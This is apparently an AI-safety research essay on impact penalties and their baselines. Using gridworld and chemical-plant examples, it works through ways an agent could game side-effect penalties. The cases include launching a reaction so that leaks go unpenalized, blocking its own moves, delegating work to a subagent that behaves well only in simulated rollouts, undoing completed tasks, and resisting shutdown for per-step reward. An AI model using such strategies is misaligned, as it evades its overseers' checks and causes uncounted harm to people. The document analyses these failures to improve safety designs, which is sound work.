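Krakovna and colleagues' formula for relative reachability has the same gap. It counts a state only if the agent would find it harder to reach now than from the baseline, so a state already lost in the baseline adds nothing to the penalty. The coffee in the car is also an overlapping harm if the crash would have ruined the seats.

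The baseline may include losses far beyond the physical damage. Relative reachability measures what the agent itself can still do. If the explosion destroys the agent along with the plant, the agent can reach no other state afterwards, so all of those states are already lost in the baseline. While the reaction is running, the agent could then break every vase in the next town without incurring a truncated penalty, even though the explosion would not have damaged them. Where a noop might disable the agent, the designer should measure harm to the things themselves, or the options of the people affected.

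Unlike the one-step rule, rollouts at least limit how much harm can go unpenalized. If the penalty measures actual damage, the unpenalized leaks can do no more total harm than the explosion would, because any harm beyond that makes the simulated future worse.

Even with that limit, the agent has a reason to do work that causes leaks while the reaction is running. Suppose it has launched the reaction anyway, for the 150, and also has to do the repair job that always leaks 10. It can avoid the penalty of 10 by doing the repair during the reaction, provided the leak stays within the area that the explosion would ruin. A reviewer can check for this by simulating the same leak in an idle plant, where the penalty is 10, and in a running one. If the penalty in the running plant is well below 9, some of the damage is going uncounted because the explosion would ruin the same area.

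## Binding later choices to lower the penalty

An agent can get a more favourable comparison by launching a reaction that makes stopping dangerous. It can also do so by limiting its own later choices, for example by giving up an option, or by handing its work to another machine and then never acting again.

### Blocking the move south

In a small gridworld example by Stuart Armstrong, a robot can move in four directions or take a noop, and it earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button eight moves away. The penalty measures attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward, p, for standing on a red button. When the robot is n moves from the red button, that auxiliary reward is worth pγⁿ, so a step from n to m moves away incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

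The robot starts seven moves from the red button. The direct route to the blue button passes three squares north of the red one, so the robot's distance from the red button falls from seven moves to three and then rises to seven again. The robot can also take a 46-move detour that never brings it closer than seven moves to the red button but takes it as far as 30 moves away.

Armstrong then adds a third plan, in which the robot uses a free action to disable its own ability to move south for the next n turns. It could still walk to the square above the red button, but it would have to wait there until the n turns were over and then take three steps south. The auxiliary reward is now worth only pγⁿ⁺³.

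With γ = 0.9, r = 2, p = 1 and a block of 31 turns, the plans score as follows:

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | rγ⁸ = 0.861 | 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) = 0.501 | 0.36 |
| Long route | rγ⁴⁶ = 0.016 | 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) = 0.872 | −0.86 |
| Block the move south, then take the direct route | rγ⁸ = 0.861 | p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) = 0.450 | 0.41 |

Staying put scores 0, so the robot does best by blocking itself.

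The robot never meant to go south, because the red button earns it nothing. But the penalty depends on how soon it could press that button, so walking past it is penalized twice, first for gaining an ability and then for losing it. If the robot blocks the move south, it is penalized once for the lost ability and can then walk to the blue button without further penalty. Armstrong calls such an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that its preferences differ from those of its later self. Other people could exploit this by selling the agent restrictions that are of no other use to it.

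The margin in the table is small. With a 31-turn block, the direct route scores higher once γ rises above about 0.91. Armstrong discounts the agent's reward but not its penalties. If both are discounted, the direct route also scores higher at γ = 0.9, by 0.50 to 0.41.

However, a shorter block of 12 turns is enough, because the walk takes eight turns and ends four squares past the square above the red button. The penalty is then γ⁷ − γ¹⁵ = 0.27 and the total is 0.59. A 12-turn block beats the direct route at every discount factor below 1, whether or not the agent discounts its penalties. A nine-step rollout does not help either, because the robot can make the block nine turns longer.

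### Where the incentive comes from

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a penalty of this kind is an ordinary reward function, and agents with ordinary reward functions are usually time-consistent. The example looks inconsistent because it treats the block as outside the robot's world. If the designer adds a state variable recording whether the move south is available, the inconsistency disappears. But the reward then depends on that variable, which Shah thought a designer would not want.

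Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, reaches much the same conclusion. One can describe the blocked robot as having fewer actions, or as being in a new state where choosing "south" has the effect of some other action. Under the second description the robot is consistent, but it still puts itself in a state where it cannot later go south. Shah's point therefore corrects the explanation of the robot's behavior but does not change the behavior.

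Armstrong concludes that the problem comes from the deviation measure, not from the stepwise baseline, which starts afresh at every turn. Attainable utility is calculated on the assumption that the agent will do its best to earn each auxiliary reward, but the agent can change what its best would be. A penalty on lasting harm at the chemical plant, with rollouts made of noops, does not rely on this assumption, so the plant's agent gains nothing by giving up an action it would never take.

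When Armstrong gave the example, he pointed out that changing the baseline does not remove the incentive. Under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, the imagined robot stays seven moves from the red button, so the real robot incurs a penalty of p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| whenever it is n moves away. It would gain by making sure it could never reach the button in fewer than seven turns. Turner agreed that other baselines can have this effect and said it is sometimes welcome. For example, an agent might keep its penalty low by becoming more capable in one narrow way instead of gaining power in general.

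### Handing the work to a second system

Suppose the idle plant has twenty repair jobs, each earning 20 and leaking 10. If the agent does them all itself, its penalty under the one-step rule is 200 and its score is 200.

Suppose the agent builds a maintenance robot to do the repairs, and earns the reward no matter who does the work. Building the robot causes no leaks, so it incurs no penalty. From then on the agent takes only noops. The actual plant and the baseline plant are identical at every step, including their leaks, so the agent scores the full 400.

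*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* gives the general argument. Under the stepwise baseline, a noop in a deterministic world never carries a penalty, whatever the deviation measure, so an agent that takes only noops from then on incurs no further penalty. The second system, known as a subagent, can pursue the reward without restriction, as long as it leaves the agent able to take a noop.

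Tending a reaction makes stopping worse, so the agent's other actions look harmless next to an explosion. Handing its work over makes stopping irrelevant, because the leaks continue whether or not anyone switches the agent off. The robot that blocks its move south lowers the penalty for walking, since walking and standing still now leave it equally far from being able to press the red button. A tester who halts the agent mid-run will discover the tended reaction because the plant explodes, but at the plant with the maintenance robot, the tester will see no change and might take that as a sign of safety.

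### Charging the agent for the act of building

Rollouts change the result for the maintenance robot. If the simulated noops run until the last repair, harm is 200 higher in the future with the robot than in the future without it. The penalty for building the robot is then 200, and the agent scores 200 whether it delegates the repairs or not.

This was Krakovna's main point in her reply to Armstrong in the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. She saw little use in testing the plain one-step rule on delegation, because that rule misses every delayed effect. She argued that with rollouts, the agent is penalized for building the second system if that system later triggers an auxiliary reward.

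In Armstrong's original example, a robot had to reach a blue button without coming too close to devices that would let it teleport. It built a second robot, which took the power to teleport and went straight to the blue button. This did not trigger the auxiliary reward, which counted only the first robot pressing a red button, and the second robot never went near that button anyway. Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary rewards that a second system is bound to trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one before the second system was built.

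Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, a problem he felt was unsolvable. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the starting state. She seems to be right about that example, but her auxiliary reward is blunt. An agent that moves a cup and leaves it there also ends up in a state other than the starting one, so it receives just as large a penalty.

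Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. A penalty for building the second system deters the agent only if the agent can do its task another way with a smaller penalty. Designers want the agent to do some useful work, so they will set the penalty's weight low enough to allow it. A second system can control its effects much more finely than a crude action can, so building one might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters, but replied that the penalty for building the second system would still reflect whatever that system did.

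She also pointed out that delegation can lower the penalty because the stepwise rule is faulty. On the winding road, a rule that values each tree separately gave the driver a penalty of 1,000 for steering round ten bends. If the agent can build an autopilot in a single step before the first bend, its truncated penalty is 0 for the whole road, because the autopilot saves the first tree without causing the loss of another. An absolute penalty falls from 2,000 to 100. An owner might welcome a good autopilot, but the agent would have the same reason to build a bad one that scratched the car at every bend, if the scratches counted for less than the penalties for steering.

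### A second system that behaves well only in the simulation

Armstrong's answer to the rollouts, in *(In)action rollouts*, is that the second system can act differently in the simulated futures. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* sets out the program more clearly. It starts from rollouts in which the agent follows some fixed policy π₀, which need not be inaction:

1. While the agent follows π₀, the second system keeps the agent's ability to earn the auxiliary rewards unchanged.
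2. As soon as the agent departs from π₀, the second system does whatever it was built to do.

The rule calculates the penalty for building the second system by simulating π₀ in both futures. The second system behaves well in both, so building it incurs no penalty. In reality the agent takes noops, which also incur no penalty, and the second system is no longer bound to behave well once π₀ would have produced an action other than a noop.

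The trick needs a difference between the rollout policy and what the agent actually does. If the rollouts consist of noops and the agent takes noops, the second system cannot tell the two apart. Armstrong suggested in the discussion under *(In)action rollouts* that the agent could signal by taking an action that is nearly a noop and carries a tiny penalty. A reader of the fuller post found a flaw in a version where the agent signals by spinning on the spot. The rule also simulates the future that begins with a spin, and the second system acts without restriction in that future, so the spin incurs a large penalty. Armstrong corrected the post to say that the second system would never be completely free if the rollouts consist of noops.

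The repairs give the same result. Suppose the maintenance robot does one repair after each signal and otherwise stands still. A signal followed by noops leads to 10 more units of harm than noops alone, so the penalties for twenty signals total 200. More generally, the signed penalties add up to the rise in stopping harm over the whole run, and the truncated penalties cannot add up to less. No system of signals can bring the total below this rise if the world is deterministic, the rollouts are complete and accurate, and the measure counts harm regardless of who causes it.

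Each of these conditions can fail. With a nine-step horizon, the agent can program the maintenance robot to wait ten turns before its first repair. Building the robot then incurs no penalty, nor does any later noop, and the agent scores 400 again. The agent can choose the delay of a machine it programs, whereas chemistry determines how long a slow reaction takes. The model also has to predict what a capable second system will do, which may be much harder than predicting an untended reaction.

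The trick can work again if a designer uses different policies for the baseline action and the rollout. Suppose the designer thinks noops are too dangerous at the plant and simulates a wind-down procedure in the rollout instead, but keeps the single noop as the baseline action. The second system can then behave well whenever it sees the agent winding down, and do as it likes while the agent idles. Armstrong recommends using the same policy for the baseline action and the rollout.

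Neither Krakovna nor Armstrong showed whether building a second system would incur a lower penalty than every useful and safe alternative. Krakovna's reply works only if the auxiliary rewards register the second system's behaviour and that system behaves in the rollouts as it will in reality. Armstrong's works only if there is a detectable difference between simulation and reality, or if the measure covers only the agent's own abilities. Both argued from toy examples and algebra. A real test would have to let an agent choose between delegating a job and doing it itself.

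### Measures of the agent's own power

Once the agent has built the second system and takes only noops, a stepwise rule with noop rollouts in effect compares the world with one in which the agent has been idle since just before it built that system. This still restrains the second system, but how much depends on what the designer measures. The literature calls attainable utility and relative reachability indexical because both measure what the agent itself could do.

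*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example in which the agent is penalized for any gain in its ability to reach a red button, which starts eight moves away. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent avoids it and takes a winding corridor of 28 moves. A second robot can take the short corridor in nine moves, which raises the discounted value of the reward of 1 from 0.05 to 0.39 at γ = 0.9. The second robot passes beside the red button, but the agent is still eight moves away, so the agent's own ability to reach it has not grown.

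To avoid the penalty, the agent must be unable to give the second robot orders, so it has to give up some control over what it built. If the robot would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could have the red button pressed within a turn, and the penalty would count that.

To measure the second robot's abilities as well, the designer would have to recognise it as an agent. The post compares the robot with a boulder rolling past the button. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning south, and the robot's program keeps the robot from turning south, so it is hard to say why the robot "could" press the button and the boulder could not.

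A penalty for losing abilities is harder to avoid by delegating. If the agent has to give the second robot its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button itself, so it incurs the penalty. Naiff and Goel likewise summarise the results as showing that delegation gets round a rule against gaining power but not one against losing it. This is a problem for the absolute difference, which penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains so that the agent would not resist being switched off, but accepting shutdown offers little protection if the agent has already built a system that keeps running.

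Turner later proposed measuring how well the agent could earn its own reward, because a second system that is useful to the agent should raise that measure. Armstrong replied with a counterexample in which the second system takes N turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the second system holds the agent back for one turn and then starts work. If the agent finishes a turn late, the second system starts at once. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn therefore lead to the same reward, so the one-step comparison shows no difference. Turner broadly agreed that the underlying problem is the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and wondered whether any design would remove the incentive to do so.

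Research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, treats the corrigibility of any new agents that an agent creates as a separate requirement. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the 2015 paper that introduced the term already included this requirement. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines a version of the attainable utility penalty with four other terms, including deference and keeping the off-switch usable, and ranks them strictly so that the task reward cannot outweigh safety. One of his theorems bounds the probability that a safety property fails, even for agents that create further agents. To rely on that bound against delegation, a reviewer would have to check that the low-impact term counts what the new agents do, not only what the first agent can still do.

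## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

An agent lowers its penalty by tending a reaction, or by building a second system and then idling, because the stepwise rule starts each comparison from a state the agent has already shaped. The initial inaction baseline instead compares the actual plant after t steps with Nᵗ(s₀). Because s₀ is the state before the agent's first action, nothing the agent does can change Nᵗ(s₀).

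Krakovna and colleagues recommended this baseline in 2020, after arguing for the stepwise baseline in their previous paper. Their main reason was an example in which the agent has to open the front door on its way to the store, and wind coming through the open door can break a vase. In the comparison world the door stays shut and the vase stays whole, so if the wind breaks the vase, the agent is penalized at every later step. This gives the agent an incentive to close the door.

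### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The 2020 paper starts from the question of why side effects matter, and answers that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If the agent breaks a vase while crossing the room, it can't put flowers in the vase next week. The designer doesn't know which task will come next, so the agent earns an extra reward for staying able to do many of them:

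$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i p_i\, \gamma^{\,n_i(s)}$$

Each future task i is to reach one particular state. The task has probability pᵢ, which the paper sets equal for all states, and the agent would need nᵢ(s) steps to reach that state from s. If the agent can't reach it, the term is zero. The factor D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every step before that.

This version gives the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose a sandwich is whole now and its owner will eat it by default. While it is whole, the agent can still do tasks with a whole sandwich and tasks with an eaten one. In the paper's two-state case of this kind, with γ = 0.99, the agent gains by preserving the first state unless tasks in the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the first.

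To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent, an imaginary copy that has taken only noops since the start. For each future task, both agents set off from wherever they are, and whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. In a deterministic world the term for each task becomes

$$\gamma^{\max(n_i,\; n'_i)}$$

where n′ᵢ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. If the owner has eaten the sandwich in the reference agent's world, no task with a whole sandwich earns anything, and the agent gains nothing by hiding it. In deterministic worlds this reward creates the same incentives as truncated relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline.

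The paper proves that, in a deterministic world, an agent with no task of its own maximises this extra reward by taking only noops. The larger of nᵢ and n′ᵢ is at least n′ᵢ, so no behaviour can exceed γ to the power n′ᵢ on any task, and taking only noops achieves this value on every task.

The result covers only an agent without a task reward, so it does not show that agents in general will not interfere. Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that it establishes which behaviour scores best but not how the extra reward ranks the others, which matters as soon as a task gives the agent a reason to act. Krakovna agreed and had no answer. Whatever follows from noops also counts as acceptable under the result. At the second plant, where someone else started the reaction, no other behaviour scores higher for an agent with no task than letting the plant explode.

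The proof fails when events are random. Suppose a person walks through the room and has a 10% probability of knocking over a vase. If the actual and reference worlds use separate random draws, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that stands guard raises this to 0.9, so it has a reason to get in the person's way. Using the same random draws in both worlds gives 0.9 with or without a guard, so guarding no longer helps. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this, but they say it is unclear how to do it in the real world, where nobody can replay the same chance events.

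### What the experiments tested

The experiments used four kinds of gridworld, in which the agent should leave the dish on the Sushi belt alone, walk round a vase, avoid pushing a box into a corner, or collect two or three coins without getting boxes stuck. The researchers compared the future-task reward with no extra reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. They also tested the future-task reward with and without the reference agent, and either calculated the reward exactly or estimated it with a small neural network.

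The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 random seeds for the exact versions and 50 for the network.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
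| Future tasks, no reference agent, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the world with three coins. The network handled that world, but the agent still got about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

For each agent, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the highest at which the agent still completed its task (or, for the network versions, earned at least 90% of the task reward). A designer can copy this procedure because it requires no hidden score. The Sushi column shows that the reference agent removes the interference.

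These experiments don't test the choice of baseline, because the researchers ran no agent with a stepwise baseline and none of the worlds contains a delayed effect of the agent's own actions. The vase breaks and the box gets stuck at once, and the sushi belt moves by itself. The researchers recommend the initial baseline over the stepwise one based on the door example, which they worked out on paper. Turner and colleagues had earlier tried both baselines in the off-switch world, which has a delayed effect, but agents with either baseline left the switch alone, so that test showed no difference between the two.

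In the door example, too, the baseline alone doesn't give the agent a reason to close the door. The example has six states, and the agent ends up at the store with the vase either whole or broken. If the agent can't turn back once it has closed the door or let the vase break, the two routes have the same number of steps and lead to the same number of states. Both routes then earn the same future-task reward if all six states have equal weight. The agent earns a higher reward by closing the door if the designer gives more weight to states with a whole vase, or if the world includes the trip home, because the agent can still break a whole vase but can't mend a broken one.

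### The plant compared with an idle plant

The first plant starts idle and stays idle if nobody acts, so the comparison plant never has any harm. The penalty after each step is the harm in the actual plant, or its rollout value if the designer adds inaction rollouts. Signed, truncated and absolute differences give the same result. The table uses β = 1, and γ = 0.99 for the rollouts.

| State of the plant | Penalty per step, no rollouts | Penalty per step, with rollouts |
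|---|---|---|
| Running, tended cleanly | 0 | 99 |
| Running, after a leak of 10 that adds to the explosion | 10 | 109 |
| Idle again, no leak | 0 | 0 |
| Idle again, after a leak of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exploded | 100 | 100 |

Even without rollouts, the agent receives the same penalty for a leak from its repair job whether or not a reaction is running, so it has no reason to start a reaction to avoid that penalty. Delegating the repairs to the maintenance robot doesn't avoid it either, because the comparison plant, where the agent never acted, has none of the robot's leaks. If a leak poisons only ground that the explosion would ruin anyway, the version with rollouts adds a penalty of just 0.1 per step while the reaction runs, but the full penalty of 10 applies once the agent winds the reaction down.

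The version without rollouts leaves out the danger. An agent that tends the reaction cleanly incurs no penalty while it keeps going, and it never incurs one if the episode ends with the reaction still running. The future-task reward has nearly the same gap. With the plant's three states as the future tasks, a running reaction lowers the average term by only 0.003, because winding down takes a single step, while an explosion lowers it by 0.66. A designer who uses the penalty to block actions one at a time would also get no warning when the agent launches the reaction.

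With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 99 at every step until it winds the reaction down. This corrects the main fault of the stepwise version. If the owner pays 150 while the reaction is still running, the stepwise rule with truncation leaves the agent indifferent to winding it down. Rollouts give the agent a strong reason to do so straight after the payment, because another step of tending brings a penalty of 99 and an explosion brings a penalty of 100 at every step from then on.

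The drawback is a very large total penalty. A launch followed by fifty steps of tending leaves the plant running for 51 steps and adds up to a penalty of 5,049, far more than the penalty for the single explosion that the tending prevents. A leak penalized by 10 is penalized by 10 again at every later step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives this repetition as a reason for preferring the stepwise baseline.

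The factor D in the future-task reward deals with the repetition. If each step's penalty counts for only 1 − γ, and the last step counts in full, a leak that lasts for n more steps before the end costs

$$10\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k + \gamma^n\right] = 10$$

in total, whenever the run ends. The 51 steps of running then cost 99 × (1 − 0.99⁵¹), or about 40. This is the same figure as the expected harm from an agent with a 1% chance of halting at each step, and for the same reason: Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the probability that it stops there. A designer who adopts these weights should know that they accept a danger in proportion to how briefly it lasts. At β = 1, a run that pays 50 at the outset would still go ahead.

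The second plant's reaction was already running when the agent arrived, so the comparison plant explodes after one noop and stays exploded. A truncated penalty therefore exempts the first 100 of any harm the agent causes. Unlike the allowance under the one-step rule, this exemption doesn't renew. After twenty leaks of 10, the agent incurs a penalty of 100 per step for the excess, whereas the one-step rule gave zero. An absolute penalty is worse because the agent incurs 100 at every step for keeping the plant intact.

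### Undoing the task to get back to the baseline

The permanent comparison that makes the agent close the door also makes it undo its own work, as with the rescued vase that it put back on the conveyor belt. The second plant shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose the owner pays 50 once when the agent makes that plant safe, and the designer uses an absolute difference with the weights just described, so that a difference of 100 costs 1 per step. Ignoring small discounts, the agent can choose among three plans:

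- It does nothing and lets the plant explode, for a score of 0.
- It winds the reaction down and leaves the plant safe, for 50 − 100 = −50.
- It winds the reaction down, collects the 50, launches the reaction again and lets it explode, for 50 − 2 = 48.

Truncation removes this particular incentive, because a safe plant is an improvement on an exploded one. But a task usually causes some change that part of the measure counts as a loss.

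Krakovna and colleagues propose handling the problem through the task reward. The designer should reward the agent for every step in which the vase is off the belt, rather than for taking it off. The agent then loses reward if it puts the vase back. They argue that the designer can't list everything the agent should avoid, but can reasonably be expected to describe what counts as completing the task.

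At the second plant, a reward of 2 for every safe step would outweigh the penalty of 1, and the agent would leave the plant alone. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to such rewards, and the plant illustrates each. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh other damage. The agent would still gain 1 per step after the penalty, so it would accept almost 100 of lasting harm elsewhere if it had no other way to make the plant safe. Second, many tasks, such as producing chemicals batch by batch, have no finished state to reward. Third, an agent that receives 2 per step while it stays on has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

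The agent can also keep the rewarded state but prevent its intended effects. In Filan's cancer example, it could keep its reward by leaving the cure in existence, but make sure that nobody can use it. People would then live and die as they would have without the agent, which is the outcome the penalty favours. Preventing this would require a reward that covers all the benefits of a cure, and Krakovna told AXRP that she was not sure anyone could write one.

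Lindner and colleagues sketch a different remedy based on a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent may undo what led to the goal, but not the goal itself or what follows from it. On the trip to the store, the open door comes before the goal, so the agent may close it. When the owner wants the house aired, the open door is the goal and the fresh air follows from it, so the agent must leave both alone. This rule works in both cases, but someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how it would work for tasks without a distinct goal.

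### Restarting the comparison after each reward

Krakovna has also suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the comparison world begins again from a room with the vase off the belt, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to put it back. Between rewards, the comparison still runs from the last restart, so the agent still has a reason to close doors behind it. The method requires occasional rewards for real achievements. If the designer adds small rewards for progress at every step, the baseline restarts each time and becomes the stepwise baseline.

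Restarting the comparison makes commitment gaming possible again. Suppose the owner of the first plant pays for each batch while the reaction is running. The first payment restarts the comparison from a running plant, which explodes one noop later. From then on, a truncated penalty exempts up to 100 in leaks, and each further payment renews the allowance. The agent can therefore launch the reaction, deliver one batch and then do the work that leaks most. It can also time leaks unrelated to the reaction, because a leak counts at every step until the next payment and so counts only once if it happens just before one.

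Krakovna's version adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run. The first reward would then carry a penalty of 99 for leaving the plant in a dangerous state. That may deter the agent from starting the batch, but if the batch is worth more than 99, the agent accepts the penalty once and then has no reason to wind the reaction down. The owner can avoid this by rewarding the agent only when the plant is idle, so that no restart begins while a reaction is running.

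Anyone who controls when the baseline restarts can control the penalty, so the designer should fix the restart conditions in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a contract to fix the default action in the same way. If an agent can trigger small rewards for itself, those rewards should not trigger restarts. Krakovna called restarts "a bit hacky" on AXRP and said she had no good answer for which baseline to use.

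### A penalty that depends on the clock

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty depends only on the previous state and the last action, but with the initial baseline it also depends on how long the agent has been running. In the kitchen example, the owner eats a sandwich at 9:05, so a missing sandwich counts against the robot at 9:04 but not at 9:06, even if the kitchen looks the same. This breaks the assumption in standard learning methods that the same state and action always bring the same expected reward.

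A designer can restore this by including a clock in the state, but then the agent has to learn about up to 20 versions of every state in a world with 20 time steps. Krakovna has suggested two ways to avoid the clock. Both use random sampling, and each has a drawback.

In her first proposal, the designer picks one moment at random from the comparison world and uses the state at that moment as the baseline throughout. If the robot works from 9:00 to 9:20, about a quarter of the draws fall before the owner eats the sandwich. When the owner eats it, the robot therefore receives, on average, about a quarter of the penalty for a lost sandwich, which restores some of its incentive to take the sandwich away.

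Her second proposal replaces the running penalty with a single penalty at the start. The designer picks a random number of steps, simulates the agent's policy and noops separately for that long, and compares the results. Like any simulation of the agent's policy, this needs a complete model of the environment. The simulation can also stop too early. Suppose the number of steps is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, and the agent plans to abandon a reaction that will explode at step 51. Half of the simulations end before the explosion, so the average penalty is 50 instead of 100. If the agent plans to tend the reaction throughout, no simulation reveals the danger unless the designer adds noops at the end.

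### When the two worlds drift apart

In a 20-step gridworld, the comparison world stays close to the real one. An agent that acts once a minute for a year would have to simulate 525,600 noops, and nobody could check the simulation against observations, because the world without the agent doesn't exist. An inaction rollout at least starts from a state that the agent has just observed. Krakovna told AXRP that the comparison world becomes "more and more different" during continuous operation and that comparing with it no longer seems relevant.

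Even a perfectly simulated baseline may not match what people mean by "impact". In an online discussion, Rohin Shah asked what impact other drivers have on someone travelling by car. The stepwise baseline compares what those drivers do with all of them falling unconscious at the wheel. That would cause crashes and an enormous traffic jam, so by this measure every driver who carries on driving has a huge impact. Krakovna replied that the initial baseline avoids this by comparing with a world in which the driver never left the garage.

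Shah had two objections. The first was that it is unclear when the comparison should begin for a person, whose life has no obvious starting point like that of a reinforcement learning episode. The second was that if people compare their situation with a world in which the other drivers never left their garages, the roads in that world are always empty and they could drive at 120 miles an hour. Anyone who can't drive that fast in the real world would then constantly feel the impact of ordinary traffic.

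Shah suggested comparing with what people expected the agent to do. By that measure, driving normally has almost no impact, and falling unconscious at the wheel has a large one. Krakovna answered that this is also a counterfactual, that it requires a lot of subjective information, and that a person may not have one settled expectation. Shah accepted that he couldn't turn the idea into code. He had offered it as an account of how people use the word "impact", not as a way to prevent catastrophes. If it were used as a penalty, it would also weaken over time, because people would soon come to expect leaks from an agent that leaks every day.

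In a long deployment, people adapt to what an agent does, so the world becomes less like one in which the agent never acted. Suppose an agent runs a plant that uses a perfectly safe process, and the plant's waste heat warms the houses nearby. Over the first winter, the residents scrap their boilers. If the heating now stopped, the cold would cause 40 units of harm. In the comparison world the residents still have their boilers, so a penalty with rollouts rises from 0 to 40 per step, although the agent is doing the same as before.

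That rise is defensible because stopping has become more harmful. It also keeps the agent from making itself indispensable on purpose, whereas the stepwise baseline would not once the boilers had gone. But the penalty is the same whether the agent talked the residents into scrapping their boilers or they decided for themselves. Either way, the agent can lower its penalty by interfering with the residents' choices. If the measure counts the pipes and the fuel but not the cold houses, the easiest way for the agent to return to the baseline is to turn the heating off in midwinter.

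Naiff and Goel note that the effects an agent would reverse under this baseline may predate the penalty. A designer who adds the penalty to a system that has been running for years should therefore start the comparison on the day it is added, so that the baseline includes everything the system did earlier, including any reaction still under way. For any long deployment, a tester can hold the agent's behaviour fixed in a simulator and let the people around it adapt. If the penalty keeps rising, the agent is being penalized because people rely on it.

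## Requiring that the agent can always be stopped safely

Once the reaction is running, a noop leads to an explosion, so comparing an action with a noop at that point means comparing it with a disaster. A designer can avoid this by adding a fallback policy, a fixed procedure that runs whenever the agent stops. At the plant it winds the reaction down, and in a car it follows the road, slows and pulls over. In an office it might hand the open files to a colleague. The designer can use the fallback as the baseline for a penalty, or can forbid any action after which the fallback could no longer prevent serious harm.

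### Comparing with a safe wind-down

The rule penalizes an action by simulating the action followed by the fallback and comparing the result with that of running the fallback straight away. The table assumes that winding down always works, with β set to 1 and no discounting.

| State and action | Harm if the agent acts, then winds down | Harm if it winds down at once | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
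| Idle: launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running: tend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running: tend with a leak | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Running: wind down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running: noop | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The penalty for a leak is now 10, as it would be in an idle plant, and the penalty for twenty leaks is 200. The agent therefore gains nothing by starting a reaction to mask the penalty for a leaky repair. No action in the table does better than the fallback, so the signed, truncated and absolute versions give the same penalties, and the absolute version no longer gives the explosion the lowest penalty. On the winding road, the agent is penalized for spilling the coffee but not for steering. This removes the oddity in the exchange between Shah and Krakovna, where drivers seemed to have a huge impact merely by staying awake.

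However, the launch is once again not penalized. That is correct if the wind-down will run whenever the agent stops, but badly wrong if the wind-down is also disabled when the agent crashes.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy they know to be safe, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They say that finding safe baselines for continuous control is an open problem that researchers have to solve before impact penalties are usable for such tasks.

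### A default or a duty

Krakovna holds that a baseline describes what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. A fallback baseline departs from this because it penalizes the agent for failing to prevent harm. At the second plant, where someone else launched the reaction, the agent now receives a penalty of 100 for a noop. The owner would agree with that penalty, because they brought the agent in to make the plant safe.

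Suppose a cleaning robot works at the same plant and could reach the control panel. If its fallback includes winding the reaction down, it is penalized 100 for ignoring a reaction that has nothing to do with its job. There is no penalty if its fallback is to park in a corner. The designer therefore decides what the robot is responsible for by writing the fallback, much as clinical guidelines determined whether an untreated patient counted as harmed by the doctor.

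A fallback that does too much brings back the incentive to interfere. Suppose a kitchen robot's fallback puts all food safely in the fridge. The owner's sandwich would then survive if the robot stopped now, so the robot incurs a penalty when the owner eats it and has a reason to take it away first.

Krakovna's default avoids these decisions, which makes it attractive for a household robot whose duties nobody has written down. The fallback is the better comparison for a plant operator or a driver, who has a fairly clear duty to leave things safe.

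### A cap on the harm from stopping

A penalty of 100 deters an explosion only while the agent has less than 100 to gain from it. A constraint has no such price. Let G(s) be the total lasting harm if the fallback runs from state s on, including harm that has already happened. It is the stopping harm F(s) with the fallback in place of noops. The rule allows an action only if the state it leads to satisfies

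$$G(s_{t+1}) \le c$$

where c is a fixed cap. For each action the agent proposes, the check goes as follows:

1. A model predicts the state that the action would lead to.
2. The model then simulates the fallback from that state until everything is at rest.
3. If the total harm is at most c, the agent may act. Otherwise the next step of the fallback runs instead.

If the current state meets the cap, the first step of the fallback always passes, because the remaining steps lead to the same end and G does not change. An agent that starts within the cap can therefore stay within it, and somebody can stop it at any step without causing total harm above c. This assumes a deterministic world and an accurate model.

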